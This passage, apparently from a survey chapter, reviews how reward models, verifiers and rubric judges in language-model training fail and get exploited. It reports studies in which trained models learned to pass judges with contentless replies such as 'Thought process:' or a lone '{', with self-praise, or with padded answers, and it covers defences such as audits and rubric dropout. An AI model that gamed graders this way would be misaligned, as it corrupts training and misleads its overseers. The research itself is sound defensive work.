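Companies also use classifiers to steer language models away from toxic text. These classifiers can do harm by flagging acceptable text as well as by missing toxic text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested several methods that use toxicity scores, including filtering the training data and filtering or steering the model's outputs. These methods lowered automatic toxicity scores but also made the models worse at handling text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. After the strongest interventions, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about text it still scored as highly toxic.

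Such disagreements become more common as training makes toxic text rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 90 toxic texts and 18 harmless ones, so 17% of its flags are mistakes. If training cuts the number of toxic texts to 5, it flags about 4 or 5 toxic texts and 20 harmless ones, so over 80% of its flags are mistakes. Further training against the classifier would then mostly remove harmless text.

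Probabilities would help with sentences the classifier is unsure about, but not if it had learned to associate a group's name with abuse and was confident about it. Welbl and colleagues did not train their models by reinforcement learning, but a reward based on the same scores would push in the same direction.

### Rule-Based Rewards

A single toxicity score combines many judgments. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, separate them. Researchers turn a safety policy into simple propositions about an answer, such as "contains an apology", "refuses to comply" or "is judgmental towards the user". A language model estimates the probability that each one is true. The reward is

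total reward = helpfulness score + Σ w_i · p_i

where p_i is the probability of proposition i and w_i is its weight. The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model. To set the weights, the researchers generate answers that follow the policy to different degrees and adjust the weights until the total reward ranks better answers above worse ones. The right behaviour depends on the request, so a brief apology may count in favour of a refusal but against an answer to a harmless question.

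Suppose an apology has a weight of +1 and a judgmental tone has a weight of −2. The grader gives an answer a 90% chance of containing an apology and a 40% chance of being judgmental. These two propositions add 0.9 − 0.8, or 0.1, to the reward. With hard labels, only the apology would count, so they would add 1. If the probabilities are correct, the weighted sum is the expected rule-based score, even when the propositions are correlated.

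In OpenAI's tests, the method achieved an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. The score measures how well a model avoids both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. The comparison with human feedback does not separate the effect of the probabilities from the effects of the simple propositions and the fitted weights.

Rule-Based Rewards preserve the grader's uncertainty about each proposition, but they do not correct its confident errors. Narrow propositions make these errors easier to find, because researchers can check the grader's output for each one against human labels.

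## Pass-or-fail checking of model answers

Rule-Based Rewards pass the grader's probabilities to the training algorithm, but for questions with a known answer, developers usually choose a simpler reward. A verifier compares the model's answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Most open reasoning models rely on this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

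A verifier's errors depend on what it checks. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". A test suite may accept code that fails on inputs nobody tested. Language models can recognize the same answer in many forms, but they tend to accept too many wrong answers. On 500 competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

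When a language model checks an answer, it assigns a probability to "yes" and to "no", but the reward depends only on the word it outputs and so discards the model's uncertainty. A program that checks answers by comparing text has no such uncertainty to discard.

Training can tolerate many errors if they are random. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours correct answers, though the gap in reward is 80% of what an error-free verifier would give. Gupta and Joshi report that one model reached 72% on the same 500 problems even when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors. Errors that depend on a feature of the answer are more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce that feature. In a controlled experiment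 where the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

### Replies with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a natural trigger of this kind when a training run collapsed. They were training the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B judged each reply, given the question and a reference answer. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of the trained model's replies were just "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these replies.

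Zhao and colleagues then tested ten replies with no content on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school competitions), AIME (harder competitions), Multi-subject RLVR (facts and common sense) and NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions). The table shows how often each judge accepted the replies.

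| Judge | Average | Highest for any reply and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models trained to grade answers. Averaging results across replies can hide a serious flaw in such a model. On AIME, General-Verifier accepted most of the ten replies less than 10% of the time but accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time.

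The experiment recorded only the verdicts, so it does not show how uncertain the judges were. There is some evidence that the larger judges were confidently wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large model may solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the reply, which would give it good reason to be confident that the two match. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

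Collecting more verdicts from the same judge did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason step by step, then took a majority vote over five verdicts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Voting does little when the same feature misleads the judge every time.

### Hardened judges

To make a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues started with the 160,000 graded answers used to train Multi-sub RM. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences usually restate the task without solving any of it, so they labelled them all as incorrect. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data, which contained none of the ten test replies.

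The resulting Master Reward Models accepted the contentless replies 0.1% of the time (7 billion parameters) and 0.8% of the time (32 billion). On 500 ordinary answers that five of the researchers had graded by hand, the smaller model's grades agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance, so the low acceptance rates did not come from rejecting everything. The smaller model was also 94.5% accurate on VerifyBench, a public test of verifiers, compared with 95.7% for o1.

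Most of the improvement came from ordinary grading data. Multi-sub RM has the same base model as the smaller Master Reward Model and lacks only the 20,000 extra examples, but it still cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples mattered more for the worst case, which they cut from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a model against the hardened judges, so it is unclear whether a long search would find new flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar defence that was tested in training. Fine-tuning a judge on replies known to fool it cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented collapse. A fresh search still found replies that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

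### Newer judges and the flaws that training finds

Some newer judges still accept empty replies. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 kinds of empty reply on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% of problems but accepted a lone "{" on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind of reply on at most 1.5% of problems. Both are open-weight models released in 2026. Lyu and colleagues did not test the latest proprietary models.

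A flaw affects training only if the model being trained produces the reply that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore predict which flaw a model will exploit first from its exposure:

exposure = (answers per training step) × (share of answers with the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3 passing answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% and passes 40% of the time has an exposure of 4.1, so the model is likely to exploit it first, even though the judge wrongly passes it less often.

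In the main experiments, a small model exploited a flaw in the judge in 12 of 36 training runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, the more accurate of two related judges was exploited in all three runs, and the other in one of three.

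Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a false pass is often the only pass in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the patterns, because only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the original model contained any of them. In three runs without planted patterns, the model never found a flaw.

### Acceptance and hacked share

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, offer a theory of how accepted errors spread once a model produces them. They call a wrong answer that the verifier accepts a hack. The acceptance p is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and the hacked share q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The total shares are then

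correct answers = p(1 − q)

hacks = pq

Suppose training raises the acceptance rate p from 0.5 to 0.8, while q, the share of accepted answers that are hacks, rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The average reward equals p, so the training log shows a large improvement. But the share of all answers that are correct falls from 0.40 to 0.32, and the share that are hacks rises from 0.10 to 0.48. If q had risen only to 0.4, the correct share would have increased to 0.48. An increase in q therefore lowers the share of correct answers only when it outweighs the increase in p.

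To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues use gradient flow, an idealized form of training in which the parameters move smoothly in whichever direction raises the average reward fastest. Acceptance can never fall under gradient flow, but the hacked share can go either way. The ratio of hacks to correct answers changes according to

rate of change of log(hacks / correct) = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

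Here s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers, respectively. When the expression in square brackets is positive, the hacked share grows.

The second term in the brackets is the hack bias, which is never negative. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

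The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For example, learning to use the format the verifier expects might help a copied answer more than a worked-out one. Leakage can also be negative, and then it opposes the hack bias.

In the simplest case, the model chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, and training can adjust each score separately. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share of accepted answers grows only if it is already more than half. Starting from q = 0.2, it would shrink. For it to rise to 0.6, as in the example above, the answers would have to share parameters in a way that favours hacks.

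Moya and colleagues simulated such sharing in a contextual bandit, a task in which the policy sees a prompt, chooses one answer and receives a reward. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, which lowered the threshold for growth to q = 0.25. With an initial hacked share of 0.1, correctness rose along with the reward. At 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout. The directions change as the model learns, so the formula describes the current moment but cannot predict a whole run from its start.

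### Three limits of the training record

A developer who suspects hacking might look for it in the training record. Moya and colleagues prove that, without further information about correctness, this record cannot support three kinds of guarantee, even if it contains every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the model's parameters and gradients.

The proofs compare worlds that have the same verifier but differ in which answers are correct. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B. In one world both are correct, in another only A is, and in a third only B is. Training uses only the verdicts, so with the same random choices it produces an identical record in all three worlds.

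No monitor can therefore reliably detect whether there are any hacks. If it raises an alarm in the world where B is wrong, it also raises one in the world where both answers are correct, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that hacks exist is not enough to identify them. A monitor that labels B as the hack is wrong in the world where A is the hack. For any accepted answer, there is a possible world in which the monitor mislabels it at least half the time.

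The third limit is that no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, because an update that makes B rarer removes a hack in one world and a correct answer in another. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference copy has the same limit, because it does not distinguish hacks from correct answers.

These results rule out guarantees that hold whatever the facts are, but some hacks are still easy to spot. Anyone reading the replies in Zhao and colleagues' failed run would see the problem at once, because they know that "Thought Process:" does not answer a mathematics question. That knowledge comes from outside the record and rules out the worlds in which such replies are correct. Hacks that look like real solutions are harder to spot, because the reader would have to check the work.

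The theory assumes a fixed verifier that returns only 0 or 1 and accepts every correct answer. Real verifiers reject some correct answers, as the figures for mathematics show. The three limits still hold, but correctness is no longer guaranteed to improve when hacks fall and acceptance rises, because the model may stop giving correct answers that the verifier rejects. The growth formula also requires gradient flow. Ordinary training takes finite steps based on samples, so it follows the formula only approximately, but the limits on detection and identification still apply to it.

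### Adding the verifier's probabilities to the record

If the verifier is a language model, developers could also record its probability of "yes". This alone would not remove the limits, because the verifier computes the probability, like the verdict, from the prompt and the answer. For a given prompt and answer, the probability is therefore the same whether or not the answer is correct. It is evidence only if there is some reason to think that it tracks correctness.

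Calibrated probabilities would let a developer estimate how many accepted answers are wrong and which groups contain most of the errors. Suppose a verifier accepts 1,000 answers, giving half of them a 99% probability of being correct and the other half 60%. If these probabilities are calibrated, about 205 of the answers are wrong, and about 200 of those are in the 60% group. The developer couldn't learn this from the pass-or-fail verdicts alone. With the probabilities, they could send the 60% group to a stronger checker.

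Removing the doubtful group would still discard about 300 correct answers along with the 200 hacks. If a calibrated verifier accepts only answers above 50%, any group of accepted answers chosen by probability alone will contain at least as many correct answers as hacks.

The probabilities would not help when the judge is confidently wrong. If a judge gives the reply "Thought process:" a 99% chance of being correct, that reply will be among those the developer has least reason to check. To find such an error, someone has to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with the truth.

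### Auditing a sample of accepted answers

Moya and colleagues use such comparisons, which they call audits, to correct training as it happens. Each audit checks whether an accepted answer is actually correct. The training program uses the hacks it finds to estimate which change in the parameters makes hacks more likely, then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If it audits each accepted answer with a probability of 25%, it counts every hack it finds four times. This makes the estimate right on average, although a small sample makes it noisy.

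Moving directly against hacks can also make correct answers rarer, because the two share parameters. The full method, projected audit correction, therefore removes the part of the correction that would change the rate at which acceptance grows:

correction = −λ · (hack gradient − its component along the reward gradient)

λ sets the strength of the correction. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so if the correction leaves acceptance unchanged, whatever probability it takes from hacks goes to correct answers. Moya and colleagues prove that hacks then decrease and correct answers increase, provided that the audits cover all the hacks the model produces and the correction is stronger than the verifier's push towards them. Partial coverage can be enough if the audited hacks point in a similar direction to the rest.

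In a bandit with a small neural network, training on the verifier alone made hacks more common. Subtracting the hack gradient without the projection reduced both hacks and correct answers at first. The projected correction reduced hacks and increased correct answers throughout. But hacks remained common when the audits covered only a small part of them.

The researchers also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. The correct answer had 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint in which the last two digits were right and at least one of the other ten was wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to give a mix of correct answers, copied hints and failing answers. The table shows averages over five runs of GRPO, measured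 on new combinations of rules and digits.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

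The plain GRPO run scored as well on the verifier as the others. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took only 72 audits per run on average and prevented nearly all the damage. The projection made no lasting difference here. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it, but the version without it later caught up. The audits therefore account for most of the benefit, since subtracting the hack gradient directly is much like penalizing each hack that an audit finds.

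The task was easy to audit because there was one obvious way to cheat, the model used it often, and a program could determine exactly whether an answer was correct. If hacks were rare, a small sample might miss them until training had made them common. A second language model could do the auditing where no exact check exists, but if it also accepted "Thought process:", its audits would miss that error.

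Occasional use of a correct verifier may not be enough to make up for a flawed one. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who alternated between the two. When they used the correct verifier every ten steps, models that would otherwise have stopped improving kept learning, though more slowly. To prevent a complete collapse, they had to use it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that triggered the false positives.

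## Rubric graders that return yes or no

A verifier can compare a mathematics answer with a reference, but many questions, such as how to treat a baby's fever, have no single right answer. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. An LLM judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) described an early version of this method, in which every verdict was 0 or 1.

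Let g_k be 1 if the judge decides that criterion k is true of the answer and 0 if not, and let w_k be the criterion's weight. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. A common version of the reward is

reward = [ Σ over w_k > 0 of w_k · g_k + Σ over w_k < 0 of |w_k| · (1 − g_k) ] / Σ |w_k|

An answer earns points for each desirable feature the judge finds and each undesirable feature the judge does not find. Dividing the points by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

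Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs that need urgent care | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives the paracetamol dose and the time between doses | 3 | Borderline | 3 or 0 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Recommends aspirin | −1 | No | 1 |

The answer gives a dose, followed only by "repeat as needed". If the judge puts the chance that this meets the second criterion at 51%, it returns yes and the reward is 1.0, but at 49% it returns no and the reward is 0.7. Weighting the criterion's three points by the probability would give rewards of 0.853 and 0.847.

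A low weight may not limit the damage. GRPO divides advantages by the spread of the group's rewards, so if the answers in a group differ only in this verdict, a passing answer gets the same advantage whether the criterion's weight is 3 or 0.3.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can also make up for missing an important one. An answer that omits the signs for urgent care but meets the other three criteria gets 0.5, the same score as an answer that lists those signs and fails everything else.

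*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) replaces the sum of the verdicts with a method that exam designers use for questions of different difficulty. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality z passes with probability Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the most probable quality given all the verdicts, so two answers with the same total can receive different rewards. This raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points across four datasets, with one training run per method. A false pass still raises the reward because the method treats each verdict as correct.

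Such errors are common enough to matter. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge used in training agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 criteria. At that rate, the judge would disagree with annotators on about three criteria per answer when using a 30-criterion rubric.

### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how training exploits these errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each run used one verifier throughout, either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded answers with the same rubrics for evaluation only.

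Before training, the researchers compared the verifiers with the panel's majority vote. False passes made up 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts. For GPT-OSS-120B, they made up 4.8% and 5.5%.

During training, the researchers graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts per subject every 25 steps. They called a criterion newly credited if the verifier had rejected it at the previous check and now accepted it. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

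exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the verifier newly credits 200 criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject the same 130, the rate is 65%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as false only if all three panel members reject it.

| Subject | Weak verifier, first check to last | Strong verifier, range during training |
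|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The rate showed no upward trend with the strong verifier. With the weak verifier, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points in medical runs on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model, so the problem was not limited to the smallest version.

The rate can rise even if the verifier makes errors at a constant pace, because errors make up more of the new credit once a model runs out of real improvements to make. But other measurements suggest that the answers did get worse. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's score kept rising.

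HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar decline. With the weak verifier, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the graders on about 3,200 medical verdicts from human experts, using a score that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Since the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of its apparent false credits may be the panel's mistakes.

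### How verifiers gave too much credit

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into types. The examples below apply these types to the fever question.

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | The rubric requires a dose and the time between doses, but the answer gives only the dose. |
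| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | The rubric requires a warning against aspirin, but the answer only recommends paracetamol. |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | The rubric requires a specific temperature limit, but the answer only discusses high fevers. |

Most failures of the first type occurred when a criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. These cases made up 32.9% of all false credits. The weak verifier produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

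An all-or-nothing verdict can cause failures on compound criteria because it cannot show that a criterion is half met. Suppose a judge passes 60% of answers that give only the dose and 95% of answers that also give the interval. On the three-point criterion, the dose alone then earns 1.8 points on average, and adding the interval earns only another 1.05. If the judge passes every answer that gives the dose, the model has no incentive to add the interval. Splitting the criterion into two, each worth 1.5 points, would restore the incentive if the judge graded both accurately.

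The grading instructions already required the verifiers to pass a compound criterion only if the answer met every part, so a stricter instruction may not be enough. Returning a probability might not help either, because it may be clear that an answer meets half of a criterion but unclear whether half should count.

### Hidden doubt or confident error

Mahmoud and colleagues recorded the verifiers' verdicts and explanations but not their confidence, so the results cannot show how many false credits were confident errors and how many were close calls that a hard label turned into full marks.

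Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) provide some evidence from graders that do report probabilities. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, they compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a submission and a criterion. The decision models give a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Many rubric errors therefore appear to be confident and shared, so a unanimous panel can be wrong.

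The probabilities were still informative. Jev's were calibrated on both sets of yes-or-no criteria, so some of its errors there came with probabilities that showed doubt. Rao and Callison-Burch's figures cannot be applied directly to the false credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, because most of the other criteria used scales with several levels and Rao and Callison-Burch did not train a model on any of the graders.

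### Flawed rubrics and strong judges

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after the medical training run that used the strong verifier. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

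| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. After training, answers met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence criteria, down from 51.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

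This pattern suggests that the model learned to write more of whatever might be on the list, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights. The judges who worked without the rubric were prompted to count false claims and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Their preference for the original model therefore partly reflects those instructions.

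This problem comes from the list of criteria, so soft outputs would not solve it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to repair the list before training. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. Another model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. They repeat this for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

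The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. Training with the repaired rubrics also produced the best model in 13 of 15 comparisons. The repair step requires each criterion to check a single requirement, so a judge should have fewer chances to pass a compound criterion that is only half met.

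### Planting a flaw in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which flaw in a judge a model is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted flaws of their own. One judge graded each answer with the rubric. A second checked for a feature unrelated to quality, such as self-praise, and added a bonus if it found one:

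reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

Here b is 1 if the second judge detects the feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They counted exploitation as starting when the reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

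| Rewarded feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| A particular format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. If 30% of good answers and 45% of bad ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.30/0.70) / (0.45/0.55), or about 0.52. Features with low ratios took longer to spread. A likely reason is that training for quality reinforces whatever tends to appear in good answers and discourages features that are more common in bad ones. The pattern is only suggestive because there were just six runs.

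Once exploitation began, the share of answers containing the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The required format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Doubling the bonus or cutting it to 0.3 barely changed how fast the format spread.

Self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. These runs cleanly test what happens when a judge reliably rewards the wrong thing. They provide no evidence about uncertainty hidden from the optimizer, because the second judge only had to detect the feature.

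### Rubric dropout

A model can exploit a flaw more easily if the same criteria produce the reward at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore remove a random share of the criteria at each training step:

reward = Σ m_k · w_k · g_k / Σ m_k · w_k

Here m_k is 1 if criterion k stays and 0 if it drops out. Within a step, all the answers to a prompt are graded on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. An answer that is ahead only because of one criterion loses its lead whenever that criterion drops out, while an answer ahead on many criteria usually keeps its lead. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

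Researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks to give a gold score. Without dropout, the largest medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On science, the gold score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

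The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

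Dropout mostly slowed the decline and had little effect on the peak. In the largest medical model, the best gold score was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with 50% dropout. A developer who could stop training at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout, but finding the peak requires a better grader than the one used for training.

Dropout does not correct the judge. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted and the gold grader rejected 41.5% of the largest medical model's criteria without dropout, and 37.9% with 50% dropout. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the average gold score slightly below that of ordinary training, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers differed most lowered the average gold score further, to 27.0%.

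Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, so when one copy is dropped, the other still rewards the same behaviour. If a requirement appears twice and each copy has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called block dropout drops similar criteria as a group, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. In the paper's main comparisons, block dropout raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

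Most of these figures come from single runs, which is a reason for caution because the one repeated setting gave inconsistent results. In the medical runs with 4 billion parameters, ordinary 50% dropout scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, which is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The 2.8-point gain for block dropout comes from the second pair of runs; in the first pair, it scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout. The science results for the largest model are stronger evidence, since both dropout rates improved the score by more than six points.

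### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues studied pass-or-fail mathematics judges, some of which accept replies with no content. They predicted that a model would first exploit the flaw with the highest exposure. In further tests, they recorded their predictions before training began.

Six runs started from a model fine-tuned on answers, 3% to 3.8% of which contained one of two planted patterns. One pattern was more common, but the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in all six runs, as well as the range of steps in which exploitation would begin.

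In four other runs, a rule blocked one known pattern, as a developer might do after discovering a flaw. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of them. Two of these runs blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first in an earlier run. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, because the model moved on to another flaw.

The prediction covers only the first exploit. In three of the four runs where the more common pattern came first, the pattern the judge accepted more often had replaced it by step 300. The exposure measured before training did not predict these replacements.

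Rubric graders may behave similarly, but Lyu and colleagues did not test any. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model never exploited two of their eight planted bonuses because of rarity, which would be expected with low exposure. Auditing a rubric grader would also require checking many kinds of criteria, whereas a mathematics judge makes one decision per answer.

### Detecting an exploit during training

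Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of an exploit. The agent is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down the step where the change began.

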